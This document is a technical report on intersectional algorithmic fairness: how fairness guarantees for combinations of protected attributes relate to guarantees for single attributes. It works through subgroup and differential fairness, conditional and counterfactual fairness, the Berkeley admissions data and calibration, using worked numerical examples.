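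Limiting the unweighted gaps between cells also limits every group's weighted gap. A group's weighted gap equals s(1 − s) times the difference between its rate and everyone else's, where s is its share of the population. The factor s(1 − s) is at most 1/4. So if no two cells' hiring rates differ by more than 20 points, no group's weighted gap can exceed 0.05, and the auditor doesn't have to list the marginal groups.

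### The case against discounting small groups

Himmelreich and colleagues use "minimal justice" for the rule against holding disadvantaged groups to a lower standard. Subgroup fairness breaks this rule whenever those groups are small. In an example from Foulds and colleagues, a model gives the favorable outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The gap weighted by group size is 0.7 × s(1 − s), where s is the minority's share of the population. It is 0.175 if the minority is half of the population and 0.007 if it is 1%, although each member of the minority has a 10% chance in both cases. Differential fairness gives ε = ln 8 in both cases.

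Size also affects what a model learns when its developers train it to reduce the measure. Foulds and colleagues trained neural networks on the census data with different penalties:

| Penalty during training | Accuracy | γ | Largest ratio between two cells (e^ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 0.041 | 5.2 |
| On γ | 83.5% | 0.026 | 3.8 |
| On ε | 81.1% | 0.006 | 1.5 |

The penalty on ε reduced γ more than the penalty on γ did, but it lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The penalties had different strengths, so this doesn't show that penalizing ε is always better. On COMPAS, however, the penalty on γ also did not reduce the weighted gaps of small groups, which rarely determine the overall γ.

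Kearns and colleagues call both kinds of tolerance in their definition necessary because nobody can enforce a strict limit on a group too small to measure. This justifies some allowance for small groups, but less than subgroup fairness gives them. Sampling error in a group's rate shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a group with 1% of the population has about 7 times the error of a group with 50%, but subgroup fairness allows it 50 times the gap. The discount also stays the same however much data the auditor collects. A bank with 100 million customers can measure the approval rate for a 1% group very precisely, but a γ of 0.01 still allows that group any rate.

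A better defense is that the weighted gap measures total harm. Black applicants in the hiring table are missing more hires than Black women alone, so a measure of missing hires should rise when the auditor merges the two Black cells. Foulds and colleagues compare this to total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare. They accept subgroup fairness as a valid notion of fairness, but object that a large total can matter more than severe treatment of a few people. An auditor who cares about both can report the weighted and unweighted gaps side by side.

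### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

Researchers still develop measures that weight groups by size. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) compares the makeup of two populations, such as the people a firm hires and the people it rejects. A group's discrepancy is the difference between its shares of the two populations, and the measure is the largest discrepancy among all cells and marginal groups.

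In the hiring table, Black women are 22.9% of the hires and 49.2% of the rejections, a discrepancy of about 26 points. Black applicants as a whole are 31.4% of the hires and 60% of the rejections, a discrepancy of about 29 points. The maximum subgroup discrepancy is therefore 0.29, which comes from a marginal group. If the auditor checked only the cells, the result would be 0.26. The measure covers marginal groups because its definition includes them, so it doesn't show that a limit on the cells also applies to marginal groups.

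*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that a group's discrepancy is its weighted gap divided by P(hired) × P(rejected). For Black applicants this is 0.065/(0.35 × 0.65) = 0.29. The divisor is the same for every group, so the same group is the worst treated under both measures. The division matters when the auditor compares firms. Suppose half of the applicants are women, and a firm hires 2% of all applicants, all of them men. Women's weighted gap is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which looks negligible, but their discrepancy is 0.51.

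The measure proposed by Němeček and colleagues, maximum subgroup discrepancy, is at least as large as the largest discrepancy in any cell and at most as large as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the cells' discrepancies. A limit on total variation does carry over from the cells to every marginal group, because it limits how much the discrepancies can add up when cells merge. However, the number of records needed to estimate total variation can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, while the number needed for maximum subgroup discrepancy grows only linearly.

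Proportional growth can still leave a wide margin of error. With ten yes-or-no attributes and 10,000 people in each population, the theorem guarantees only that, with 95% confidence, the true discrepancy is at most 0.14 above the measured one. This is a worst-case bound, so the error will usually be smaller.

Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimization to avoid checking every group in turn. This general method searches among discrete choices and can prove it has found the best one. The later paper uses the same search to train models, adding a fairness constraint only when it finds a group that violates the limit. Often fewer than ten constraints are enough. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a Python toolkit for auditing models, includes the measure. The search covers all the groups, so it does not miss marginal groups, but small cells still have little effect on the measure. *Intersectional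 Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* concedes that neglecting groups with few records is a shortcoming, but argues that checking the groups an auditor can evaluate is still worthwhile.

### Tolerating a small share of bad cases

Molina and Loiseau relax the requirement differently in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*. They suggest that guaranteeing fairness for every group may be pointless when there are a huge number of groups, and that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand is fair to an extent. A company might compensate the few people affected.

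The simpler version of the definition compares how common a randomly chosen person's outcome is in that person's cell and in the whole population. A system is (ε, δ)-probably fair if the probability that these two rates differ by more than a factor of e^ε is at most δ. Among n people, the expected number for whom the rates differ by more than this factor is at most nδ.

Measuring the share of people whose cell is far from the population rate can reveal problems that the weighted gap doesn't. Molina and Loiseau describe a population with one cell of 1% and 990 cells of 0.1%. A model first accepts everyone in the 1% cell and half of the people in each small cell. It then accepts everyone in half of the small cells and nobody in the other half, while still accepting everyone in the 1% cell. The largest weighted gap among the cells is 0.00495 both times, but the share of people whose cell is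 more than 10 points from the population rate rises from 1% to 100%.

The tolerated share can grow when cells merge. Suppose a firm hires 50% of all applicants, and ε is ln 2, so a group's rate for an outcome can be at most twice or at least half the population rate. The applicants from one small country are:

| | Share of all applicants | Hiring rate | Population rate divided by group rate | Hired members, as a share of all applicants |
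|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1% | 10% | 5 | 0.10% |
| Men | 0.5% | 50% | 1 | 0.25% |
| Women and men | 1.5% | 23.3% | 2.14 | 0.35% |

The firm hires about 50.4% of everyone else, whatever their gender or nationality. When the auditor checks gender and nationality together, only the hiring rate for women from this country breaks the limit, and δ is 0.001. When the auditor drops gender, the women pull the country's combined rate below 25%, so the men from this country also count toward δ, which rises to 0.0035. A guarantee with δ = 0.001 therefore holds for combinations of gender and nationality but fails for nationality alone.

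The version that compares two randomly chosen groups behaves in the same way. Its δ rises from about 0.0020 to 0.0070.

Only the people the firm hired are counted here. These women are hired at one fifth of the population rate, but they are rejected only 90/50 = 1.8 times as often, which is within the limit. Inheritance would still fail if the auditor instead counted everyone in a badly treated group, meaning one more than 25 points below the population rate, because the share would still rise, from 1% to 1.5%.

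No fixed multiple of δ is enough to cover the marginal groups. If the men were 14% of applicants and the firm hired 26% of them, they would be just within the limit on their own. The combined rate for the men and women would be 24.9%, just outside the limit, and δ would jump from 0.001 to 0.037. Merging groups can also hide a problem. If the men were 2% of applicants and the firm hired 50% of them, the combined rate would be 36.7%, and δ would fall to zero.

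Setting δ to zero restores inheritance only if every cell has some hires and some rejections. Suppose women from the small country are 1% of applicants and the firm hires none of them. There are no hired women from that country to count as bad cases, and the group's 100% rejection rate is exactly twice the population's 50%, so δ is zero. If men from that country are another 1% of applicants and the firm hires 40% of them, the country's combined hiring rate is 20%, and δ for nationality is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004. Molina and Loiseau's experiments avoid this case because they use only sets of attributes for which every cell has both outcomes.

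Part of the guarantee still carries over. If the auditor sets aside every cell that breaks the limit for any outcome, the remaining members of each marginal group satisfy the limit when compared with the original population rate, because their rate is an average of cell rates within the limit. An auditor who reports δ can also list the cells set aside, so that readers can see whether the exceptions fall mostly on women or on people from one country.

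## Fairness with other factors held fixed

Auditors often compare groups only among people who are alike in some other respect, such as women and men who applied to the same department or have the same risk score. As the hiring table showed, a conditional guarantee of this kind doesn't carry over to the overall gap. It can even hold perfectly while women and men fare very differently overall. Suppose a university admits 90% of applicants of race 1 and 60% of applicants of race 2, whatever their gender:

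| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Race 2 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Both races | 66 of 100 (66%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |

The gap between women and men of the same race is zero, but the overall gap between women and men is 18 percentage points. The joint gap is 30 points because it includes comparisons between people of different races. It is an upper bound on the overall gap, consistent with the averaging proof.

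To bound the overall gap using a conditional guarantee, one also needs to know how much the groups' makeup differs. Suppose the rates for women and men of the same race differ by at most d, and the rates for women of different races differ by at most R. Let t be the share of women who would have to change race for women to have the same racial mix as men. The overall gap is then at most d + t × R. Here the bound is 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18 points.

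### A mistaken theorem about confounders

The same problem arises when the factor held fixed isn't a protected attribute. Foulds and colleagues use "confounder" for a variable that could be a legitimate reason for a gap, such as the department a student applies to. Their version of differential fairness for such cases requires a mechanism to be ε-differentially fair among the applicants to each department separately, so the least fair department determines ε.

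They then state a theorem: a mechanism that is ε-differentially fair within every value of the confounder is also ε-differentially fair overall. Islam and colleagues repeat the theorem and its proof, and conclude that fairness in each department protects the university's overall admissions "even in the case of a Simpson's reversal". The theorem is false, as two departments are enough to show:

| | Women | Men |
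|---|---|---|
| Easier department | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Harder department | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Both departments | 32 of 100 (32%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Within each department, women and men have the same admission rate, so ε is 0. Overall, the university admits men 68/32 = 2.125 times as often as women, so ε is ln 2.125 ≈ 0.754. The ratio rises to about 49.5 if one department admits 99% of its applicants and the other admits 1%, and 99% of men apply to the first and 99% of women to the second.

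The proof starts correctly, by writing each overall rate as an average over departments. For admissions, the ratio of the men's rate to the women's is

(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.68 / 0.32.

In each product, the first number is the department's admission rate and the second is the share of men or women who apply there. The proof then divides every term, above and below the line, by the women's admission rate in that department. This turns the fraction into

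(0.8 + 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 1.

This step changes the fraction because it divides the terms for the easier department by 0.8 and the terms for the harder one by 0.2. Dividing every term by the same number would leave the fraction unchanged.

Foulds and colleagues also claimed that the privacy and economic guarantees would hold for overall admissions, but those guarantees fail too. In the example, the odds that an applicant is a man are even at first, and rise to 68 to 32 once we learn that the university admitted the applicant. None of the journal's three reviewers questioned the theorem in their published reviews of the article by Islam and colleagues, and no correction appears to have followed. The separate theorem about dropping protected attributes doesn't depend on this one.

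### Conditions under which the claim holds

The claim is true if the confounder is independent of the protected attributes, meaning that every group applies to each department in the same proportions. In the example, if half of the women and half of the men applied to each department, the university would admit 50% of each group.

Independence can be relaxed in exchange for a weaker guarantee. Suppose that, for every department, the proportions of any two groups applying there differ by at most a factor of e^κ, where κ = 0 means independence. Within a department, the groups' admission rates differ by at most a factor of e^ε. Each term in one group's average admission rate is therefore at most e^(ε + κ) times the matching term in the other's. The same bound holds for the sums, so the overall mechanism is (ε + κ)-differentially fair. In the example, κ is ln 4 = 1.39, because four times as many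 men as women apply to the easier department, and the actual overall ε of 0.754 is within that limit.

An auditor could also treat department as a protected attribute and compare every pair of gender-department combinations. The ordinary theorem then applies and also gives a limit of ln 4, the logarithm of 80% divided by 20%. But this guarantee would restrict how much departments can differ in selectivity, which few universities would accept.

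A conditional guarantee can even be empty. If all the men apply to one department and all the women to another, no department has both groups to compare. The university could then admit every man and no woman, and ε within departments would still be 0.

### The Berkeley admissions study

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the fall of 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. In 1975, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found no significant difference between women's and men's admission rates in the typical department. Women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. Bickel and colleagues blamed the overall gap on biases in society rather than on the admissions committees.

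The statistical software R includes the counts for the six largest departments, which Bhadane and colleagues also use:

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 89 of 108 (82%) | 512 of 825 (62%) |
| B | 17 of 25 (68%) | 353 of 560 (63%) |
| C | 202 of 593 (34%) | 120 of 325 (37%) |
| D | 131 of 375 (35%) | 138 of 417 (33%) |
| E | 94 of 393 (24%) | 53 of 191 (28%) |
| F | 24 of 341 (7%) | 22 of 373 (6%) |
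| All six | 557 of 1,835 (30%) | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) |

About half of the men applied to A or B, the two departments that were easiest to get into, compared with 7% of the women. The largest ratio between men's and women's admission rates in any department is 1.33, in department A, where women did better. The overall ratio is 1.47 in favor of men. The faulty proof treats each outcome separately, so if it were valid, the overall ratio for admissions could not exceed 1.33. Once rejections are included, the theorem's conclusion happens to hold for these data, with an ε of 0.77 in department A and 0.38 overall. It also holds for University X with race in place of department, which may be why that example didn't reveal the mistake.

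The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes Bickel and colleagues' conclusion as a claim about the direct effect of sex on admission. He imagines an experiment in which women apply to the same departments but write "male" on the form. If the women in the table had been admitted at the men's rate in each department, their overall rate would have been 30.2% instead of 30.4%, so the average direct effect is close to zero. Bhadane and colleagues warn that such an average can hide opposite biases in different departments. In the table, women did better in four departments and men in two, although most of the differences are small.

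The statistician William Kruskal raised a deeper objection, which is that something else may influence both where people apply and whether they get in. His example was the applicant's state of residence. Suppose a department admits 60% of men from within the state and 20% of men from elsewhere, but only 50% and 10% of women. If half of its male applicants and three quarters of its female applicants are from within the state, it admits 40% of each:

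- men: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%
- women: 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%.

The department looks fair, yet it puts every woman at a 10-point disadvantage against a man from the same place.

Bhadane and colleagues ask what the data can prove if such hidden factors may exist. Suppose sex has no direct effect on decisions. Then, for any department, the share of all female applicants who apply there and get in, plus the share of all male applicants who apply there and are rejected, can't exceed 100%. Each applicant would get the same decision from that department whatever their sex, so the first share includes only people it would admit and the second only people it would reject. The same holds with the sexes reversed. The Berkeley data satisfy all these inequalities, so Bhadane and colleagues call the fairness of the admissions "undecidable".

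We learn very little about Berkeley from that verdict. Department C received 32% of the women and 12% of the men, and for every other department the two shares add up to less. No sum could therefore exceed 44%, so the data would have passed even if every department had admitted all the men and rejected all the women. No better test is available, because Bhadane and colleagues prove that any data satisfying the inequalities are compatible with no direct effect. A firmer answer requires more information about the applicants or stronger assumptions about what is hidden.

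Their second dataset covers 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university, which gave its highest distinction to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. The gap remains within academic fields, but the result is again "undecidable" once hidden factors are allowed.

### Dropping attributes while keeping the conditions

Conditional fairness carries over to any subset of the protected attributes as long as the conditions stay the same. If a mechanism is ε-differentially fair for race and gender within every department, it is also ε-differentially fair for gender alone within every department. The averaging proof applies within each department, with weights based on that department's applicants.

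The auditor can also move race from the protected attributes to the conditions and compare women with men of the same race in the same department, because the original guarantee already covers those pairs. But the auditor can't drop a condition, because that adds comparisons the guarantee doesn't cover. Equalized odds, for example, is conditional on whether a person is qualified, so it doesn't imply equal overall selection rates.

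### Ignoring the attributes and treating like people alike

Some definitions hold everything about a person fixed except the protected attributes. The simplest is fairness through unawareness, which Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) define in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* as not explicitly using a protected attribute in the decision. A rule that uses neither race nor gender doesn't use gender, so fairness through unawareness for a combination of attributes trivially guarantees it for each attribute and subset.

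An auditor who can't look inside a model can't directly check what information it uses, so Ceragioli and Primiero suggest checking individual fairness. In its simplest form, this requires the same output for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute. If a model gives the same output whenever two applicants differ only in race, gender or both, it does so when they differ only in gender. This follows without any averaging, because the condition already covers changes to gender alone. The same reasoning applies when small differences are allowed. If changing race, gender or both never moves an applicant's chance of a loan by more than 5 percentage points, changing gender alone can't do so either.

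Dwork and colleagues proposed a more general version, in which people who are similar by some measure must receive similar outcomes. If this holds for every combination of protected attributes, it also holds for each attribute and subset of attributes for the same reason, provided the auditor keeps the same measure of similarity.

Ceragioli and Primiero also express the idea in terms of what a model predicts when given more information about someone. In their example, the model predicts a 60% chance of a loan for a 27-year-old, non-white applicant who is married or divorced, and adding the applicant's gender must not change this. If adding any combination of race and gender leaves the chance at 60%, adding gender alone must too, because the result is an average of chances that are all 60%.

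None of these definitions implies equal overall rates. The firm with the test cutoff, for example, ignores group membership but hires one group about three times as often as the other. A rule can also ignore race and still depend on something closely related to it, such as zip code.

### Counterfactual fairness

Holding everything else fixed can give the wrong comparison if a protected attribute has already affected the rest of a person's record. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) uses law school admissions as an example. If race and gender influence test scores, comparing a woman and a man with the same score ignores whatever lowered hers. Counterfactual fairness, proposed by Kusner and colleagues in 2017, instead compares the actual outcome with what would have happened to the same person if the attribute had been different, along with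 everything it affects.

For people with record x and protected attributes a, it requires

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

for every outcome y and every alternative a′. Ŷ(a) is the decision they receive with their actual attributes, and Ŷ(a′) is the one they would have received with the alternative ones. Both sides describe the same people, so differences in makeup between women and men can't affect the comparison.

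American courts often use similar reasoning. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) cites the "but-for" test in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, under which a court asks whether the outcome would have changed if the plaintiff's sex had been different. That test changes one thing at a time, so it matters whether a fairness guarantee for joint changes to several attributes also covers a change to only one.

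Fairness for every combination of protected attributes guarantees fairness for each attribute and subset if it holds for each individual. Suppose no combination of age and marital status would change a given applicant's chance of a loan. Then being older would not change that chance, even though the applicant might also have been married, because the guarantee covers that combination.

The definition above is weaker, because it compares averages over everyone with the same record. It can then fail for a single attribute if one protected attribute affects another, as age affects marital status. Suppose half of the applicants are "steady", meaning that their marital status would be the same at either of two ages, and the other half are "changeable", meaning that it would be different. Each combination of age and marital status contains equal numbers of both, and nothing else in the record separates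 them. The lender's model uses a hidden trait that does, which gives these chances of a loan:

| If the applicant were | Steady | Changeable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger and single | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Younger and married | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Older and single | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Older and married | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Every joint change leaves the average chance of a loan at 50%, so the model is counterfactually fair for age and marital status together. If we change only the age of the younger single applicants, the steady ones would be older and single, and the changeable ones would be older and married. Both groups would have a 100% chance of a loan. The average rises from 50% to 100%, so the model isn't counterfactually fair for age.

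Assuming that no protected attribute affects another rules this out. Changing someone's age would then leave their marital status the same, and the guarantee would cover the new combination. A less restrictive assumption is that, among people with the same record, the marital status they would have at another age is unrelated to how the model would treat them under each combination. No one can verify this second assumption from data alone, because nobody is observed at two ages in otherwise identical circumstances.

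### Counterfactual fairness and equal rates

Rosenblatt and Witter prove that counterfactual fairness, unlike unawareness and individual fairness, implies equal overall rates if people's background characteristics are independent of their protected attributes. In admissions, for example, counterfactual fairness means that women would have had the same admission rate if they had been men. If women and men also have the same mix of background characteristics, that rate equals men's actual rate. Bhadane and colleagues prove the same for their model of Berkeley, so the actual admissions, with their gap of almost 10 percentage points, would not be counterfactually fair.

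Without that assumption, the implication fails. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives the case of characteristics that a protected attribute doesn't cause but that may still be associated with it. Suppose a bank considers only whether an applicant's parents were rich, and approves 80% of those with rich parents and 20% of the rest. An applicant's own race didn't make their parents rich, so changing it doesn't change the decision. But if 80% of one race and 20% of another had rich parents, the bank approves 68% of the first and 32% of the second.

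Fairness for every combination also fails to guarantee fairness for each attribute and subset when the definition treats some effects of an attribute as fair. Kusner and colleagues suggested such a definition for the Berkeley admissions case. It treats only the direct effect of sex as unfair and accepts the effect through choice of department. The overall admission rates of men and women can then differ as much as their choices of department do.

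Rosenblatt and Witter also argue that equal rates imply counterfactual fairness, which would make the two "basically" equivalent. Their proof lets the analyst choose the causal model, and they choose one in which the decision itself serves as the hidden characteristic. Silva objects that a causal model has to describe the world. Suppose a firm hires the top half of women and the top half of men by test score, which gives equal rates. Whether this is counterfactually fair depends on how a woman would have ranked among the men if she had been a man. If each person's rank would be the same either way, the hiring is fair. If people's scores as women and as men follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, a third of the women hired would have been rejected as men. No experiment can measure that correlation, because nobody takes the test both as a woman and as a man.

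This is a serious practical weakness. Foulds and colleagues add that a counterfactually fair model usually can't directly use anything the protected attributes affect, which may exclude nearly every feature in the data. Group rates are cruder, but an auditor can calculate them.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

Holding a factor fixed means treating any gap it explains as fair, so the choice of factor needs its own justification. One of the journal's reviewers asked Islam and colleagues what a "legitimate source of inequity" meant, a question that can't be answered with mathematics.

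A protected attribute is a poor choice of factor to hold fixed. In the first example, the 18-point gap between women and men arises entirely because the university admits race 1 more often than race 2. Comparing women and men within each race hides the gender gap, but auditors should question the racial gap that causes it. A joint guarantee counts that racial gap, which is a good reason to prefer it when all the factors are protected attributes.

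Holding a factor fixed can also hide unfairness when the organization controls that factor. An employer that assigns women to lower job grades can pay everyone in a grade equally and still pay women less. Comparing pay only within each grade would hide the effect of those assignments.

Choice of department is a harder case, because applicants make it themselves. One reason to compare women and men within departments is to respect that choice. But Islam and colleagues note that discrimination varies widely between fields of study and strongly influences what women choose to study. If women avoid a field because they face discrimination there, their choice doesn't make the resulting gap fair.

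The right comparison also depends on whether the auditor is judging the committees or the university. In the two-department example, each department has 100 applicants, and the university gives one 80 places and the other 20. The committees couldn't produce equal overall admission rates even if they admitted women first. The easier department has only 20 female applicants and the harder one has only 20 places, so at most 40 women could get in, compared with 60 men. The university, however, could give each department 50 places. It would then admit 50% of both women and men without any change in how the committees treat applicants. An auditor judging the committees should compare applicants within departments, while one judging the university should also compare the overall rates.

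## Why fairness on each attribute does not give fairness for combinations

The averaging proof works in only one direction. The rates for Black women and white women limit the rate for all women, but the rate for all women may say little about theirs, because very different numbers can have the same average. Kearns and colleagues illustrate this with a checkerboard pattern, in which a system accepts everyone in two opposite cells and nobody in the other two:

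| | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 (100%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Black and white | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

An auditor who compares women with men, and then Black applicants with white applicants, finds no gap, even though the gap among the four combinations of sex and race is as large as possible.

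In a milder case from Ceragioli and Primiero, two opposite cells have 90 favorable outcomes out of 100 and the other two have 180 out of 240. For example, a bank might approve 90% of Black women and white men, but only 75% of white women and Black men. Each race and each gender then has 270 approvals out of 340, or about 79%. Checking race and gender separately therefore doesn't reveal that the bank refuses white women and Black men 2.5 times as often as Black women and white men.

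Moving hires between groups in a table produces more examples. Adding ten hires each for Black women and white men, and taking ten each from white women and Black men, leaves every row and column total unchanged, so the hiring rate for each race and each sex stays the same.

If women, men, Black applicants and white applicants are each hired at exactly the population rate, Black women can't be below that rate while white men are above it. If Black women have ten fewer hires than the population rate would give them, white women must have ten extra for the women's total to match the rate, and Black men must have ten extra for the Black applicants' total to match. White men must then have ten fewer for the men's total to match.

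A fairness rule that allows small gaps can hold for each attribute and still fail for a combination. Suppose the four groups are equal in size, and a firm hires 20% of Black women, 30% of white women, 30% of Black men and 40% of white men. Women are 10 points behind men and Black applicants are 10 points behind white applicants, so a 10-point limit holds for each attribute, but Black women are 20 points behind white men.

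A marginal rate limits a cell's rate more tightly when the cell makes up a larger share of the group. In the hiring table at the start of this report, the firm hired 120 of 500 women, and 400 of the women were Black. If it had hired all 100 white women, it could have hired only 20 of the 400 Black women, or 5%. If it had hired no white women, the rate for Black women would have been 30%. The rate for Black women must therefore be between 5% and 30%, while the rate for white women could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

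Fairness for every pair of attributes doesn't guarantee fairness for combinations of three. Suppose the eight combinations of race, gender and age (over or under 40) are equal in size, and a firm hires an applicant exactly when an even number of the labels "woman", "Black" and "over 40" apply. Every group defined by one or two attributes has a hiring rate of 50%, but each combination of all three has a rate of 0% or 100%. With ten yes-or-no attributes and equally sized combinations, the same rule gives a rate of 50% to all 58,024 groups defined by one to nine attributes, but a rate of 0% to half of the 1,024 full combinations.

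### Which groups must share the population rate

Suppose a firm hires 350 of 1,000 applicants, including 35% of the women. If 400 applicants are women, it hires 140 of them and 210 of the 600 men, which is also 35%. So if a group has the population rate, the rest of the population does too. If two groups with no members in common both have the population rate, the combined group does too, because both their hires and their members add up. But if two groups with the population rate overlap, the people who belong to both may have a different rate, as in the checkerboard.

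A collection of groups is a Dynkin system if it contains the empty group and is closed under two operations: taking everyone outside a group, and combining groups that don't overlap. (For infinite populations, the second operation also covers infinite sequences of groups.) Derr and Williamson (2023), in *The Set Structure of Precision*, study these systems because they describe which events have exact probabilities when others have only a range. An auditor who has totals for each attribute but not for the combinations is in this position, and might know the exact hiring rate for women but only that the rate for Black women is between 5% and 30%.

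Derr and Williamson's smallest example of a family of sets that isn't closed under intersection uses four points, numbered 1 to 4. Besides the empty set and the full set, the family contains {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. These four pairs correspond to the groups defined by two yes-or-no attributes. If the points are Black women, white women, Black men and white men, in that order, the pairs are women, men, Black people and white people. In the checkerboard, these are also the only groups of cells with the population rate, apart from the empty group and everyone. The other two pairs, {1, 4} and {2, 3}, have rates of 100% and 0%.

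The union of two overlapping groups can also fail. In the checkerboard, women and Black applicants are each hired at a rate of 50%, but the firm hires only 100 of the 300 people who are women, Black or both. Derr and Williamson prove that, in any such system, the overlap of two groups belongs to the system exactly when their union does. For hiring, this holds because adding the hires among women to those among Black applicants counts Black women twice, so any extra hires in the overlap must be missing from the union. Black women have 50 more hires than the population rate would give them, and the union has 50 fewer.

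The π–λ theorem, a standard result in probability, shows that an auditor must add to the list the overlaps of the groups already on it. A π-system is a collection of groups that contains the overlap of any two of its members, and a λ-system is another name for a Dynkin system. By the theorem, if every group in a π-system has the population rate, so does every group formed from them by taking overlaps, unions and complements.

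For race and gender, it is enough to check women, Black applicants and Black women. If all three have the population rate, then removing Black women from women leaves white women with the same rate. Removing Black women from Black applicants likewise leaves Black men with that rate. White men are everyone else, so they have it too. Every other group defined by race and gender combines some of these four non-overlapping groups, so it also has the population rate.

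This saves very little work. Ten yes-or-no attributes require 1,023 checks, one for each set of labels, and there are only 1,024 cells. The cells are a simpler choice because two different cells have no members in common, so the cells and the empty group already form a π-system. Checking the cells is therefore enough, unlike checking only the groups for single attributes.

### What survives a tolerance

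If each group's rate only has to be close to the population rate, a group can meet this requirement while its complement, everyone outside the group, does not. Suppose a firm hires 500 of 1,000 applicants, and 900 of the applicants belong to one group. If the firm hires 495 people from that group, the group's rate is 55%, only 5 points above the population rate. But the firm then hires only 5 of the other 100 applicants, a rate of 5%, which is 45 points below the population rate.

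Non-overlapping unions still work, because the rate for the union is an average of rates within the tolerance. The averaging proof uses only this operation, so it works for approximate guarantees too. (Under the size-weighted definition of Kearns and colleagues, it is the other way round: complements always have the same score, but unions can have a higher one.)

The shortcut of checking only women, Black applicants and Black women relies on subtraction to infer the rates for other groups, which is unreliable when an auditor allows a tolerance. Suppose 450 of 500 women are Black, and a firm hires half of the women and half of the men of each race. If it hires 243 of the Black women, their rate is 54%, and the rate for all Black applicants is between 50% and 54%. All three groups are within 5 points of the overall 50% rate. But only 7 of the 50 white women are hired, a rate of 14%. An auditor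 who allows a tolerance therefore has to check every combination of race and sex directly.

### Scores that are fair for race and for gender

Stewart proves that the reverse inference also fails for systems that score people, including under calibration, the requirement that scores match outcomes. The example has seven people. One unqualified white man scores 0, and everyone else scores 2/3:

| Qualified, among people who score 2/3 | Women | Men | Women and men |
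|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| White | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Black and white | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 |

The score is calibrated for women, men, Black people and white people, but it is too low for Black women and too high for Black men and white women. Stewart notes that such an error can also help the group. If the score predicted reoffending instead, one that was too low would favor Black women.

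Equalized odds can also hold for each attribute but fail for combinations. In another of Stewart's examples, the score is perfect for Black men and white women, but Black women and white men all get 1/2 whether or not they are qualified. The average score of unqualified people, which is Stewart's version of the false positive rate, is 0 in the first two groups and 1/2 in the other two. Yet it is 1/4 for men, women, Black people and white people.

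A more surprising result is that calibration for some attributes can make it impossible for others, unless the score is perfect. One of Stewart's examples has six people:

| | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Qualified | Qualified | Unqualified |
| Women | Unqualified | Unqualified | Qualified |

Each racial group has one qualified and one unqualified member, so a score calibrated for race must either give both members 1/2 or be exactly right about both. If the score is also calibrated for gender but is not perfect, it must give 1/2 to either the white and Black pairs or the white and Latino pairs, and be right about everyone else.

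Now suppose the Black man and the Latina woman are gay and the other four are straight. Under either option, exactly one gay person scores 1/2. That person is either qualified or not, so the share of qualified people among gay people who score 1/2 is 0 or 1, and the score isn't calibrated for gay people. Only a perfect score is calibrated for race, gender and sexual orientation together.

This result matters less for large populations, because the example has only one person in each combination of race and gender, or cell. Suppose at least one cell contains both qualified and unqualified people. If each person's score is the share of their cell that is qualified, the score is calibrated for every cell, and so for every attribute, without being perfect. This is impossible only when each cell's members are all qualified or all unqualified, which becomes more likely as an auditor adds attributes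 and the cells shrink.

A score that assigns everyone their group's average reoffending rate is easy to construct but hard to defend. Stewart points out that it gives an innocent person in a group with a high reoffending rate a higher risk score than an innocent person in a group with a lower rate. Calibration for a few attributes is therefore usually possible, but it doesn't guarantee that individuals are treated well.

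Stewart also considers calibration for every possible way of dividing a population. Only a perfect score meets this standard, because each person is alone in a group under some division. A person is either qualified or not, so calibration for a group of one requires a score of exactly 1 or 0. If each group is allowed an error of up to ε, every person's score must still be within ε of the correct value.

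Allowing a tolerance doesn't help with predictive equity, a weaker requirement that people with the same score be equally likely to be qualified regardless of their group. If a qualified and an unqualified person share a score, dividing the population into qualified and unqualified people gives two groups whose qualification rates at that score are 100% and 0%, which violates any tolerance below 100 percentage points.

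Few people would ask for fairness to every possible group, including the group of qualified people. But the relevant groups can change, as in the shoe-size example, so an auditor may later have to add a group for which the score is biased. Stewart suggests either accepting some bias and keeping it away from the groups that matter most at the time, or looking for another conception of fairness. Auditors who work from a list of protected attributes have in effect chosen to accept some bias.

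### When single-attribute gaps do limit the joint gap

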